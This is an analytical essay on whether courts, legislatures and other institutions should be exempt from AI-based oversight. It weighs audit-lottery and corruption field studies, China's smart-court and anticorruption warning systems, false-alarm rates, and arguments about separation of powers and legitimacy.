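# Which Human Institutions Should Stay Outside the Reach of AI Oversight

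## What AI oversight of an institution means

AI oversight of an institution is the use of artificial intelligence to observe, assess or steer the people who run it. Courts, legislatures, armed forces and companies already answer to human inspectors, such as auditors, appeal judges, parliamentary committees and reporters. An AI system can do part of that work, and can do it across every ruling, payment, message and meeting record an institution produces. Some institutions have long claimed a right to work partly out of sight. Whether they should keep all or part of that right against AI is a question about how to divide power, and it has become a practical question in the past few years.

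AI oversight mainly reduces the work of reading an institution's records. State auditors traditionally check a sample of transactions and extrapolate, so a fraudulent contract outside the sample goes unseen. Machine learning models can scan every transaction and pick out a smaller set for the auditor to examine, as AlWuhaib explains in a journal for Asian state auditors. Judges and lawmakers also lack the time to read everything. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) describes a US air-quality rule in which changing one number took three years, 700,000 public comments and a 200-page preamble. Caputo argues that AI could let courts, Congress and the public question records of that size with far less effort. Some governments have already built systems on this scale. China's top court said in 2022 that its "smart court" system reached the desk of every working judge in the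 country, as Chen reported in the South China Morning Post. According to the technology site The Decoder, the court also said that the system learns from 100,000 cases a day and checks them for possible wrong decisions or corruption.

### People watching machines, machines watching people

Much of the writing on AI and oversight is about the reverse case, in which people supervise AI. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer et al., 2026), for instance, offers a framework for human oversight of AI systems. In practice, the two kinds of oversight can look alike. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* proposes full logs of how government uses AI, and software that reports suspicious AI behavior to bodies such as congressional committees. Similar software could read officials' messages, but officials, unlike AI systems, have careers to lose. The distinction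 is harder to draw once an agency hands an official's work to AI, because anyone who reads the system's logs is then also reading the agency's decisions.

An official's use of AI as a personal tool is not oversight, because nobody else receives any findings. Schneier on Security's *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* describes a hypothetical legislator who uses a trustworthy AI tool under his exclusive control to turn principles into bill text. This would become oversight if the tool's logs went to the party leadership.

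### Five degrees of reach

An AI system that oversees an institution can read records, flag anomalies, score individuals, steer decisions or trigger sanctions. An imaginary appeal court can illustrate how much these functions differ. Its judges, who include Judge Marin, decide 3,000 cases a year.

Suppose the system only reads. It transcribes hearings, indexes judgments and links them to the court's calendar and expense accounts. Marin's work doesn't change, but her record is no longer obscure, because anyone with access can find out in minutes how often she has ruled for a given ministry. California's legislators already work under this condition. The news organization CalMatters keeps a searchable database of the state's legislation, votes, political money and hearing transcripts, and its software produces a weekly email on each of the 120 legislators (*About Digital Democracy*).

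Flagging adds a judgment about what is odd. The software compares each item with a pattern and picks out the departures, such as an expense claim for a day when the court did not sit, or a four-year sentence where similar cases drew eighteen months. *China* (2025), a country profile from Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government, describes a platform at the high court of Jiangsu province that predicts the sentence in a case, calculates how far the actual sentence departs from the prediction, and issues a warning when the ratio passes a fixed threshold. Under such a system, Marin has to be ready to explain rulings that nobody would have noticed before, most of them honest. Say that ten of her court's 3,000 rulings are corrupt, and that the software catches all ten but also flags 2 percent of the honest ones. That 2 percent false alarm rate produces about sixty false alarms, six for every corrupt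 ruling.

Scoring moves attention from the ruling to the judge. Marin now has a number beside her name, perhaps for how often a higher court reverses her or how far her sentences differ from her colleagues'. People may forget one odd ruling, but a score builds up over many rulings and will be available when someone considers her for promotion. The CalMatters system does something similar with politicians. It measures how closely lawmakers vote with powerful lobbying groups, according to So Does It Matter's *Tracking the votes of your legislator*. In Kazakhstan, a tool for judges reportedly calculates the "accuracy and fairness of sentences", according to the Blavatnik School of Government's *Kazakhstan* (2026). The tool rates sentences rather than judges, though it would be a small step to sort the sentences by judge.

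Steering happens before the judge decides. As Marin drafts, her screen shows a recommended outcome, and if she departs from it she must explain herself to the court's president before she can issue the judgment. Luo (2026) describes a similar practice in Chinese courts in *Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity*, drawing on fieldwork and documents. Software there compares a draft with earlier rulings and sometimes proposes a correction, and judges must justify deviations to court leadership before proceeding. Judges at one Jiangsu court, where a platform drafts entire opinions from templates, described the result as "multiple-choice justice". Other Chinese tools put less pressure on judges. The Blavatnik School of Government notes that in a drunk-driving case, for example, a judge can enter the facts, see the average sentence in similar past cases and disregard it. Marin would keep the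 formal power to decide under either design, but using it to depart from the recommendation is harder when she must first justify herself to the president.

Finally, the system's output can trigger a penalty. If Marin's deviation score crosses a set threshold, the software takes her off criminal cases or opens a disciplinary file. The Chinese "abnormal judgment warning" that The Diplomat (2019) described comes close to this. When a judgment differs significantly from those in similar cases, the system automatically alerts the judge's superiors and prompts them to begin supervising her or him. A person still decides what happens next.

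An institution need not pass through these degrees in order. A court could adopt a steering tool without ever scoring anyone. A ban on AI judges can also still allow the use of AI to monitor human judges. Guidance from China's top court in 2022 requires judges to make all rulings but allows AI results to serve as a reference in "judicial supervision and management", according to China Daily's *AI assistance to boost efficiency of judicial sector*.

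### Monitoring and optimization

AI monitoring is the part of AI oversight that reads records or conduct and reports on them, without directing anyone. AI optimization is the part that pushes an institution towards a measured target through scores, prompts, rewards or penalties. Reading and flagging are normally monitoring, while steering and sanctions are normally optimization. Scores can be either. For example, a table of judges' reversal rates is monitoring when it appears in a research article, but it becomes optimization when it is given to whoever decides promotions, because judges then have a target, even if nobody intended to set one.

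The distinction matters because an objection to one does not necessarily apply to the other. A critic might point out that agreement with past rulings is a poor measure of justice, since those rulings may be wrong. That is a good reason not to prompt Marin to conform, but it is no reason to reject software that searches the court's accounts for payments from litigants. A critic might also say that judges will argue less frankly if software reads their notes. That is an objection to monitoring, even where nobody has set a target, but it does not apply to a sentencing calculator that Marin consults alone and that keeps no record. *AI can assist justice delivery, but cannot be decision-maker* (2026), from the news agency IANS, covers a September 2026 speech in which Justice N V Anjaria of India's Supreme Court relied on a related distinction: AI can help find patterns across hundreds of cases,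 but it should not determine the outcome of a particular one.

Official statements can blur the two. In April 2025, Reuters' *Musk's DOGE using AI to snoop on U.S. federal workers, sources say* reported claims by two unnamed sources that the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Elon Musk's cost-cutting team in the US government, was using AI to search at least one federal agency's communications for hostility to President Trump. The agency, the Environmental Protection Agency, replied that it was looking at AI to "better optimize agency functions" and was not using it in personnel decisions, according to Engadget's *DOGE is reportedly using AI to monitor government comms*. That reply denies one use of AI to reward or punish staff but leaves open whether anyone was reading their messages. One manager had reportedly already told staff to "be careful what you say, what you type and what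 you do".

### Who watches

In AI oversight of an institution, the overseer is the AI system together with the people who choose its data, rules and targets and receive its findings. The same software can have quite different effects depending on who those people are.

An institution can use AI to oversee itself. In Kazakhstan, only judges and court staff can use a platform that compares rulings and picks out anomalies, according to the Blavatnik School of Government. In the Chinese city of Yibin, each court chooses in advance which kinds of case the system will flag, and a person at a higher court assesses the warnings, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Automation and Digitalization of Justice in China's Smart Court Systems*. People outside the institution may still influence this kind of oversight. The Kazakh platform went into commercial operation by order of the head of state,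 according to an article on the website of the Kúria, Hungary's supreme court.

Another branch of the state can monitor an institution instead. From December 2022 to June 2023, nine Chinese prosecutors' offices tested a system that searched criminal judgments for possible grounds to challenge them. Outside bodies can also do this, and state auditors are the most active example. The State Audit Office of Israel (2026) has presented a workflow with AI tools at every stage of an audit, from planning to follow-up. India's state auditor is developing a large language model platform alongside tools for anomaly detection and risk scoring, according to News Arena's *CAG taps AI, machine learning to improve public auditing quality* (2026). Lithuania's state auditor uses simpler software that applies predefined rules to flag items such as duplicate payments for human auditors to examine, as the National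 Audit Office of Lithuania's *Robotic auditing already in Lithuania* explains.

The public can also do the overseeing, usually through the press. CalMatters has an AI tool that scans its legislative database and suggests stories to reporters. A company can also become part of the overseer, sometimes without anyone having decided that it should, because whoever turns a legal standard into software has some say in what the software treats as a deviation. When Shanghai's high court and the technology firm iFlyTek built a system to assist judges in criminal trials, more than 400 officials advised about 300 company staff on the legal standards behind the code.

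### Separation of powers, independence, accountability and legitimacy

Political thinkers were asking who may oversee whom long before computers existed. In *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748), the French jurist Montesquieu set out the doctrine of the separation of powers. He distinguished legislative, executive and judicial power, and argued that liberty cannot survive when one person or body combines them. James Madison took up the doctrine in 1788 in the *Federalist*, a series of essays defending the proposed US Constitution. In number 47 he agreed that the accumulation of all three powers in the same hands is tyranny, but he read Montesquieu as allowing each branch some part in the work of the others, so long as none holds the whole power of another. In number 51 he proposed keeping the branches apart by giving each the means and the motive to resist the rest ("Ambition must be made to counteract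 ambition"), and by making its members depend as little as possible on the others for their pay.

On Madison's view, one branch may watch another, but problems begin when watching turns into control. Prosecutors exercise an ordinary check when they read Marin's published rulings and appeal some of them. They go well beyond that check if they also set the score that determines her salary.

Independence is the ability to decide without hoping for reward or fearing punishment from another power-holder. The most direct threat to it is dismissal. In June 2026 the US Supreme Court, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, ended a ninety-year-old arrangement under which Congress could protect the heads of expert agencies from removal by the president. Independence also depends on who controls careers and surveillance. An account of Kazakhstan's judicial reforms on the Kúria's website lists a judicial council's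 control over judges' careers among the changes, and describes the authority to approve surveillance of judges as a possible source of pressure from law enforcement.

Caputo defines accountability as democratic control, which makes government respond to the public will, and legality, which uses law to constrain arbitrary power. Both require that outsiders can understand what officials did and why. Judges are normally accountable through public hearings, written reasons and appeals, not through a superior who can order a different result. A court can therefore be both accountable and independent, although more of one often makes the other harder to maintain.

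Legitimacy can mean an institution's right to be obeyed (the normative sense) or the public's belief that it has that right (the sociological sense). An institution can have either without the other. For example, the public may trust a corrupt court because it hides its bribes well.

### What a shield can cover

A shield is a legal or technical rule that keeps an institution, or part of its work, out of AI oversight. The broadest shield covers a whole institution. At Marin's court, it would bar AI from everything, including the expense accounts and published judgments.

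A shield for one function is narrower. It might protect deliberation, meaning the drafts, notes and conversations through which a panel reaches its decision, while leaving payments and the assignment of cases open to inspection. A shield can also protect named individuals. The system could then study the court's sentencing as a whole, but not produce a finding about Marin or any other identifiable judge. Any of these rules can be limited to a particular degree of reach or to particular watchers. For example, a court might accept flags from its own inspectorate but refuse them from the justice ministry.

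If AI oversight covers every institution, whoever controls the overseer may gain power over the bodies whose job is to check them. Exempting some institutions reduces that risk, but it may let corruption, the abuse of entrusted power for private gain, grow in them unnoticed.

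## Corruption in unmonitored bodies and what monitoring does about it

The case against shielding institutions from oversight rests on the claim that officials who expect nobody to check their work are more likely to abuse their position. Economists usually model this as deterrence, comparing what an official stands to gain from a corrupt act with what they can expect to lose. Researchers have tested versions of it in the field since the early 2000s, mostly on mayors and village officials. Their results generally favor monitoring, although the effects are modest and do not always last.

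### The deterrence model

Suppose a contractor offers an official a bribe of size b. Let p be the chance that someone detects the bribe and punishes the official, and let F be the cost of that punishment, including fines, lost salary and any time in prison. An official who cares only about money, and who treats a 10 percent risk of losing 100,000 as equivalent to a certain loss of 10,000, takes the bribe when

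b > p × F

With a bribe of 10,000 and a penalty of 100,000, an official breaks even when the chance of detection, p, is 10 percent. If p is 5 percent, the expected penalty is only 5,000 and the official accepts the bribe, but if p is 15 percent, it is 15,000 and the official refuses. A government can therefore reduce bribery by raising either the chance of detection or the penalty. *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) traces this approach back to at least a 1974 paper by the economists Gary Becker and George Stigler.

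In practice, p is the product of the chances that an auditor examines the right project, notices the bribe and finds evidence that will stand up. If auditors examine every project, notice half of the bribes and can prove one in ten of those, p is 1 × 0.5 × 0.1, or 5 percent, and the official in the example still accepts the bribe. AI oversight mainly raises the chances of examining and noticing. It helps less with proof, and it cannot make a reluctant prosecutor bring a case.

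The model also assumes that the monitor is honest. Olken points out that if supervisors are corrupt too, closer supervision may only move money from one official to another. If an auditor will conceal any finding for a bribe of 20,000, an official who is caught loses 20,000 rather than 100,000, and the break-even chance of detection rises from 10 to 50 percent.

A shield against AI does not reduce p to zero, because human auditors, reporters and whistleblowers can still do their work. The harm from a shield therefore depends on how far AI would have raised p and how strongly officials respond when p rises. Most of the field evidence is about how officials respond.

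### Brazil's audit lottery

In 2003 Brazil's federal government began choosing municipalities by public lottery and auditing how they had spent federal money. The Office of the Comptroller General sends 10 to 15 auditors to each municipality for one to two weeks. They examine the accounts, inspect public works and check that services reach residents. The office then publishes its findings and passes them to prosecutors. In São Francisco do Conde, in Bahia, auditors found that the local government had paid 5 million reais for a road that should have cost about 1 million. The contractor had no experience in construction and had paid another firm 1.8 million to do the work. It later emerged that the contractor had given the mayor's family an apartment worth 600,000 reais.

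Because chance decides which municipalities the auditors visit and when, researchers can compare places that should otherwise be alike. In *Exposing Corrupt Politicians*, Ferraz and Finan (2008) used the lottery to test whether voters punish corruption once they know about it. Among 373 municipalities whose mayors could stand for re-election in October 2004, they compared those audited before the vote with those audited afterwards, at the same level of reported corruption. An audit before the election cut the mayor's chance of re-election by seven percentage points where auditors found two violations, and by almost fourteen points where they found three.

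Local radio made a large difference. In municipalities with one station, two violations lowered the mayor's chance of re-election by eleven points, while a clean report raised it by seventeen. Losing office is part of the penalty F, so publishing an audit can increase deterrence even if no court hears the case. The gain for clean mayors also matters for shields, because an institution that nobody can inspect cannot easily show that it is honest.

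Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2018), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, asked whether audits also change how officials behave later. By then the lottery had drawn some municipalities more than once, so within each lottery they could compare municipalities facing their first audit with those audited before. Auditors found about 8 percent fewer corrupt acts in the previously audited municipalities. Simple mismanagement, such as incomplete documents or badly stored medical supplies, did not measurably change. This suggests that the audits made officials warier of stealing rather than better at administration.

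Fear of legal consequences seems to explain most of the change. Avis and colleagues fitted a model of politicians' choices to the data and attributed 72 percent of the reduction to this fear. An earlier audit raised the likelihood of a police crackdown or a mayor's conviction by 20 percent, mostly in municipalities that were the seat of a judicial district. Monitoring of mayors therefore depends partly on courts that will act on what auditors find, and corrupt courts would weaken it.

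A mayor's chance of being audited during one term ranged from 8.6 percent in the state of Minas Gerais to 26.4 percent in Rio de Janeiro. Even if every audit ended in punishment, the official in the earlier example would take the 10,000 bribe in Minas Gerais and refuse it in Rio. But mayors could not know how many lotteries the government would hold during their term, and they appear to have updated their guesses from local news. In municipalities with an AM radio station, each additional audited neighbor reduced corruption by 7.5 percent.

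The threat of an audit can reduce waste or corruption before any audit takes place. Avis and colleagues describe an experiment by Zamboni and Litschig in which the comptroller's office told 120 municipalities that it would audit 30 of them a year later. The announcement raised their audit risk by about 20 percentage points, and the share of local procurement processes involving waste or corruption fell by about 20 percent.

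These gains are useful, but in a random sample of the audit reports, Avis and colleagues found that officials had diverted 30 percent of the money examined. An 8 percent reduction in corrupt acts would leave most of those losses in place.

### Indonesia's village roads

Olken tested a much larger increase in monitoring. In 2003 and 2004 he studied 608 Javanese villages that were each about to build a road with government money. Before construction began, a randomly chosen group of villages were told that the central government's audit agency would certainly examine their project. The other villages had about a 4 percent chance of an audit. The auditors would read out their results at an open village meeting, so an official caught stealing faced public embarrassment even though prosecution was rare.

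After the villages finished building their roads, Olken's engineers took core samples to estimate how much rock, sand and gravel the roads contained. His team also surveyed suppliers about prices and villagers about wages. Olken used this information to estimate each road's actual cost, and he counted the gap between that estimate and the village's reported spending as missing money. It came to 27.7 percent in villages without the promised audit and 19.2 percent in villages with it, a reduction of nearly a third.

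The size of the effect is somewhat uncertain. The estimate for roads alone fell to 4.8 percentage points and was no longer statistically significant in one version of the analysis, which effectively dropped about a quarter of the comparison groups. When Olken included smaller works built alongside the roads, the estimates stayed close to nine points in every version.

Even when an audit was certain, almost a fifth of the money still went missing because, in the terms of the model, the chance of punishment remained low. The auditors reported a problem in 90 percent of the villages they visited, but mostly a procedural one, such as a badly kept ledger or a tender that did not follow the rules. Missing receipts are suspicious, but they do not prove theft. Audits had their strongest effect where the village head faced an election within two years and so had more to lose. AI that examines more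 records would have the same problem if the records don't contain proof.

Officials also shifted to a form of favoritism that the auditors did not check. In audited villages, relatives of village government officials were eight percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road than in unaudited ones, and relatives of the project's head were fourteen points more likely. About 30 percent of all households had such work, so these increases were large. Officials may have hired relatives out of nepotism, or because they wanted workers they could trust during an audit. Olken thinks nepotism is more likely, partly because officials' relatives tended to get the better-paid skilled jobs, but he does not consider the question settled.

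AI monitoring might close that gap by comparing payrolls with family registers. The overseer would then hold data on officials' relatives as well as on public money, and officials might again switch to another kind of corruption. In the villages, officials already avoided lying about whatever was easy to verify. They reported the prices of materials almost exactly and inflated the quantities instead.

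Olken also tried having villagers monitor the projects. His team handed out hundreds of invitations to the meetings where project officials accounted for their spending, and attendance rose by about 40 percent. Total missing money barely changed, although less of the money meant for wages disappeared. Villagers had a personal stake in their own pay, whereas checking the gravel would have been some trouble for whoever did it and benefited everyone only a little. Cheap AI tools could reduce that trouble for citizens and reporters, but the villagers lacked a reason to act, even though they already seemed to know more about missing materials than about missing wages.

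### Puerto Rico's fading gains

In Puerto Rico, the improvement after an audit did not last. An independent comptroller audits municipal governments in a fixed order that dates from the 1950s, so whether a report comes out shortly before or after an election is close to random. Bobonis, Cámara Fuertes and Schwabe (2016), in *Monitoring Corruptible Politicians*, found considerably less corruption in municipalities whose report appeared before the election. In later audits, those municipalities were no less corrupt than the others, yet their mayors won re-election more often.

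Bobonis and colleagues argue that audits help voters choose politicians who respond to incentives, but not necessarily honest ones. A mayor who behaves well while a report is due gains a good reputation, which makes it easier to behave worse afterwards. They conclude that governments need to sustain audit programs over the long term and publish the results shortly before elections.

Predictability may also help explain why Puerto Rico's results differ from Brazil's. Puerto Rican mayors could work out roughly when the auditors would next come, while Brazilian mayors could not. Continuous AI monitoring would leave no gaps between audits, which is an advantage over both programs. However, officials monitored by the same system every day would also have plenty of time to learn what it misses.

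Audits can also increase corruption in neighboring municipalities. In *Norms of Corruption in Politicians' Malfeasance*, Bobonis, Kessler and Zhao (2023) found that when two thirds of a Puerto Rican municipality's neighbors had an audit report published before an election, reported corruption in that municipality rose by 10 percent, and findings against mayors and vice-mayors rose by 34 percent. They argue that politicians care about their standing among their peers, and that where most peers are corrupt, a clean-up elsewhere can weaken the social reasons for behaving well. In Brazil, neighbors' audits had the opposite effect. They suggest that mayors learn about their own risk from a new program, which would matter less in Puerto Rico, where the audits had been running for decades.

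### Choosing whom to audit

Even a large audit agency can send people to only a few places a year, and machine learning can help it choose them. Ash, Galletta and Giommoni (2021), in *A Machine Learning Approach to Analyze and Support Anti-Corruption Policy*, trained a model to predict corruption in Brazilian municipalities from 797 categories in their published budgets. They trained it on municipalities that had already been audited for corruption, and it correctly classified 72 percent of the cases it had not seen. Given one corrupt and one clean municipality picked at random, it would rank the corrupt one as riskier about 77 percent of the time.

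The researchers then simulated choosing municipalities by predicted risk instead of by lottery. Brazil's lottery selected about 203 municipalities in an average year, and auditors found serious corruption in 47 percent of them. If the agency had audited the 203 with the highest predicted risk, it would have found serious corruption in 86 percent. The agency could have used 45 percent fewer audits to catch as many corrupt municipalities as the lottery did. The version that Ash and colleagues published in 2025 also reports that targeting could detect almost twice as many corrupt municipalities with the same number of audits.

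In the simulation, targeting raised a corrupt municipality's chance of being audited in a given year from 3.7 to 6.7 percent. With a penalty of 100,000, the smallest bribe worth taking would rise from about 3,700 to about 6,700, so the official offered 10,000 would still accept. The model can score every municipality at almost no cost, but auditors still have to visit and collect evidence. Although targeting makes better use of a fixed number of auditors, a government that wants much stronger deterrence also needs more auditors or heavier penalties.

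Targeting also creates problems that a lottery avoids. Brazil's model would have sent auditors to some parties' mayors more often than to others', and it somewhat understated the risk in municipalities run by one large party, the PMDB. Ash and colleagues adjusted the policy so that each of the five main parties faced the same audit rate, and the share of audits that found corruption fell only from 86 to 84 percent. Someone still had to decide to look for the imbalance and correct it.

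Gaming is harder to fix, because mayors who know that their budgets determine who gets an audit have a reason to move money into categories that look harmless. Ash and colleagues therefore recommend keeping some random audits, which give every municipality some risk of inspection, including those that have learned to fool the model. Random audits also produce new data for retraining it.

Random audits have a further advantage over police records as training data, because police records cover only what the police looked into. De Blasio, D'Ignazio and Letta (2022), in *Gotham city. Predicting 'corrupted' municipalities with machine learning*, used Italian police archives to forecast corruption crimes in municipalities and got more than 70 percent of their forecasts right. But a model that learns from such archives may treat a place as clean because nobody ever investigated it, which would tend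 to make an institution with a long tradition of secrecy look very clean.

An agency could also use the same tool to hide corruption, by auditing the municipalities with the lowest predicted risk and truthfully reporting that it found almost none. Ash and colleagues calculate that such an agency would detect corruption in 3 percent of its audits, compared with 47 percent under the lottery.

### China's warning systems

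China has gone furthest in applying such methods to officials. The largest reported results come from Zhejiang province, which introduced a system in 2021 to monitor the use of public power at the local level. By August 2025 the system had produced 198,000 "red" warnings, of which investigators had verified 73 percent. They had also passed on 59,000 leads about possible wrongdoing and recovered 1.409 billion yuan. These figures come from the *China Discipline Inspection and Supervision News*, the newspaper of the Communist Party's anticorruption body, as quoted by 马江博说趋势 (2026) in *用AI查贪官* ("Using AI to find corrupt officials"), a commentary on the Phoenix news site. The newspaper is part of the hierarchy that runs the system, and the figures come without an outside evaluation.

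The system connects 153 government databases and holds 6.4 billion records of official actions. Much of its work is simple comparison. In the Zhejiang city of Ningbo, for example, a similar system flagged a village official who was drawing a public subsidy while claiming more than 50,000 yuan in unemployment insurance. Two departments held the records, and each payment looked proper by itself. Zhejiang's inspectors have also written more than 300 rules based on the methods they saw in over 1,000 past cases. According to 马江博说趋势, human-written rules like these still account for most detection across China, while large language models mainly help with guidance and paperwork.

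It is unclear what investigators verified in the 73 percent of warnings they confirmed. That rate implies about 145,000 confirmed warnings, more than twice the number of leads. Many of the confirmed warnings were presumably real irregularities that did not point to wrongdoing by anyone, such as an accidental duplicate payment. The figures also don't measure how much corruption the system missed.

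A narrower system in Wuhan covers the funds that residents pay into for housing repairs. From August to the start of November 2026, it produced 260 alerts and 65 leads, and investigators opened cases against 107 people and disciplined 57, again according to the party's newspaper. In one case, a building firm with only a few employees and no construction crew had won repair work worth 66.1 million yuan at 116 housing compounds over five years. The system compared repair accounts, staff records and activity logs, and within a month inspectors had opened cases against nine public employees. A human auditor could have found each of these facts, but would have needed a reason to look for them together.

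Reports from other places show far more false alarms. An essay by Lü Jingsheng, translated by Cowhig (2026), describes 43 data models that party inspectors built in Jingmen, Hubei province. The models flagged more than 3,900 suspicious entries, which yielded 85 leads, or about one for every 46 flags. Lü, who is enthusiastic about the technology, presents this as a success. It may well be one if checking an entry takes a few minutes, but not if every flag starts an inquiry into a named person.

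Chinese authorities also avoid the popular term "AI anticorruption", and in June 2026 the party's central inspectors called for "steady and prudent" work on language models for discipline inspection. 马江博说趋势 explains this caution by arguing that an identifiable person must be legally responsible for opening a case and deciding on a punishment. In a bid-rigging case in Jiangshan, Zhejiang, software flagged the winning bidder's unusually high score in old tender documents, but investigators had to verify the warning before a court sentenced an official to two and a half years in prison.

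### Who can switch the monitor off

Monitoring can be abandoned when the people under scrutiny have a say in whether it continues, as an earlier Chinese system shows. Party inspectors and researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences developed Zero Trust, which cross-checked officials' records in more than 150 government databases. Chen reported in the South China Morning Post in 2019 that it had helped to catch 8,721 officials since 2012, although its trials covered only 30 counties and cities. By then several localities had stopped using it, including Mayang county in Hunan province.

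One of the researchers suggested that local officials were uncomfortable with the technology. The deterrence model would predict this, since many of those officials would have faced a higher chance of detection. But there were also respectable reasons to hesitate, because Zero Trust gave poor explanations of why it had flagged someone, which left inspectors to build each case themselves, and its legal authority to search so many databases was doubtful. Either explanation could account for what happened in Hunan. A rule that lets an institution opt out of oversight will be ambiguous in the same way, because corrupt officials and officials with sound objections can both use it.

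Albania tried to take officials out of public procurement altogether. In September 2025, Prime Minister Edi Rama named Diella, an AI assistant on the government's online services portal, as the "minister" responsible for procurement. Rama promised it would make public tenders entirely free of corruption. The national information technology agency had developed Diella with help from Microsoft. In December 2025, special anticorruption prosecutors had the agency's director and deputy director placed under house arrest in an investigation into suspected tender-rigging at the agency.

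The investigation did not concern Diella's decisions, and an accusation does not prove guilt. Still, it exposes a weakness in the idea of an incorruptible machine. An AI system cannot spend a bribe, but a bidder can try to bribe the people who set its criteria, supply its data, award its maintenance contracts or write the technical requirements of each tender. In the Jiangshan case, the specifications matched equipment that a favored businessman was offering, so software that faithfully scored the bids would have chosen him.

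### How many flags are right

Even an honest overseer with a good detector can raise more false alarms than correct flags when corruption is rare, as in the example of Judge Marin's court. Suppose a government has 10,000 officials, of whom 2 percent, or 200, are corrupt. Its software flags 80 percent of the corrupt officials, or 160 people, and 5 percent of the 9,800 honest ones, or 490 people. Only about one in four of the 650 flagged officials is corrupt.

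The result depends heavily on the starting assumptions, as the following variations show. All of them assume 10,000 officials.

| Situation | Corrupt officials flagged | Honest officials flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% corrupt, 80% caught, 5% false alarms | 160 | 490 | 25% |
| Stricter threshold: 50% caught, 0.5% false alarms | 100 | 49 | 67% |
| Original detector, 47% corrupt | 3,760 | 265 | 93% |
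| Original detector, then an equally accurate independent review | 128 | about 25 | 84% |

The third row uses roughly the rate of serious corruption that auditors found in Brazilian municipalities. This high rate helps to explain why prediction looked so promising there. When nearly half the targets are corrupt, even a mediocre detector will usually be right about the ones it flags. The same detector's flags would be wrong much more often in a judiciary where one judge in fifty takes bribes, and more often still where one in five hundred does. The rate also depends on the unit of analysis, since a municipality can count as corrupt because of one crooked contract even when most of its employees are honest.

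A stricter threshold or a second review removes most of the false alarms, but both also miss more corrupt officials. The stricter threshold in the table misses half of them, and the second review misses 32 of the 160 that the software had found. The review works this well only if its errors are unrelated to the software's. An investigator who trusts the score, or sees the same misleading records, will tend to repeat the software's mistakes.

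False alarms can also weaken deterrence. Let q be the chance that an honest official suffers the penalty by mistake. An honest official then faces an expected penalty of q × F, so an official takes the bribe when b exceeds (p − q) × F. Suppose p is 12 percent, which would deter the 10,000 bribe if honest officials were never punished. If q is 5 percent, the difference is only 7 percentage points and the official accepts. Punishing officials on the basis of a flag is therefore unjust to honest ones and gives them less reason to stay honest.

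Repeated screening adds to the problem. If the software ran once a year and each year's errors were independent, 40 percent of honest officials would be flagged at least once within a decade. In practice, the software would probably wrongly flag the same people repeatedly, such as those with unusual jobs or complicated family finances. Fewer officials would then come under suspicion, but some would have to clear their names every year.

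Screening is still useful. In the original example, an investigator would find one corrupt official in every fifty by picking at random, but one in every four by starting from the flags. The flags are a good way to decide where to look first but a poor basis for punishment, since three in four flagged officials would not be corrupt.

### From local spending to other institutions

Nearly all of this evidence concerns local executives who spend public money, which is easier to study because spending leaves something to measure. Olken could dig up a road and compare it with the receipts. Researchers have no equivalent test for a court judgment, a vote in parliament or an order to a military unit. The text of a ruling, for example, can't reliably show whether a judge took a bribe, since a corrupt judge may write an ordinary ruling and an honest judge may write a strange one.

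The findings probably do apply to those institutions' finances. Courts pay for buildings, legislators claim expenses and defense ministries buy equipment, and a false invoice looks much the same in all of them. Exempting these accounts from monitoring would give up a method that has reduced theft elsewhere. The evidence is much weaker for using AI to judge the content of decisions, where there is no agreed measure of a corrupt outcome and no random audit to train a model on. China already applies AI to judges' rulings, but its published figures on anticorruption warnings mostly concern payments, contracts and benefits.

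In Brazil, Indonesia and Puerto Rico, auditors from a higher level of government examined a lower one, and voters, prosecutors or neighbors could act on what they found. But a national supreme court or legislature has no higher level of government above it, so its overseer would usually have to be another branch of the same state, which may have its own reasons for wanting to find wrongdoing.

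## Whether AI oversight weakens an institution's legitimacy

Suppose that AI oversight works, and an institution makes fewer mistakes and takes fewer bribes because of it. Some legal scholars and philosophers have raised objections that would still apply. Put together, they make the following argument:

1. Some institutions have authority because accountable people reach their decisions and answer for them.
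2. AI oversight moves part of those decisions to whoever chooses what the AI measures.
3. The public cannot contest that move.
4. Therefore the institution loses authority, even if its decisions improve.

The conclusion is mainly about normative legitimacy, an institution's right to be obeyed, though public trust may fall as well. Each premise holds for some AI systems, but all three rarely hold together for a system that only monitors.

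### Where authority comes from

Being good at a decision does not entitle anyone to make it. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (Stone and Mittelstadt, 2024) gives the example of someone who would manage a friend's money better than the friend does, but still has no right to take over the friend's finances. The paper therefore separates who may hold a power from how they use it and for what ends. Accuracy and fairness concern how a power is used. Someone with better judgment than a judge still may not sentence people, because they have not been legally appointed to do so.

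If this is right, better outcomes cannot by themselves justify transferring power to the wrong people. Someone who judges procedures only by their results would reject premise 1. Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), finds it hard to accept judging procedures this way, because it could justify cruelty to a witness if cruelty made the verdict more accurate. But he also rejects ignoring results, since a respectful process can still lead to clearly bad decisions, so he weighs both. On his approach, the argument's conclusion is too strong, because an institution that loses some legitimacy by giving up control might regain it by deciding better.

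*A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (Schmitz and Bryson, 2025) explains why the accountable party has to be a person. Accountability requires someone who responds to penalties. People respond to them because they value their freedom, rank and income, while software has nothing comparable to lose.

But human decisions are less transparent than they look. *The Challenges of Artificial Judicial Decision-Making for Liberal Democracy*, a paper on the website of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), argues that human judges are black boxes too. Their written reasons may rationalize preferences they are unaware of, and many citizens could not follow a complicated judgment. This is a good reply to anyone who objects to AI only because it is opaque. It is a weaker objection to premise 1, because Marin's name is on the ruling and a higher court can reverse it,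 whether or not her stated reasons were the real ones.

The premise also matters more for some decisions than for others. Caputo distinguishes routine decisions, such as whether an applicant's medical condition meets the legal definition of disability, from choices between competing values, such as how much economic disruption to accept in return for lower emissions. When an official applies fixed criteria, most of the decision's authority comes from the statute, but voters need to be able to hold someone responsible for a choice between values.

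### Who chooses the measure

COMPAS, a tool that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend, is a standard example of how power can shift from the state to a private company. Courts in more than 20 US jurisdictions use it in bail or sentencing decisions, and its formula is a trade secret. Stone and Mittelstadt argue that its developer, Northpointe, gained influence over who stays in jail before trial, a power the state previously held. In their view, Northpointe's influence needs its own justification, even if the courts already had a right to decide on bail.

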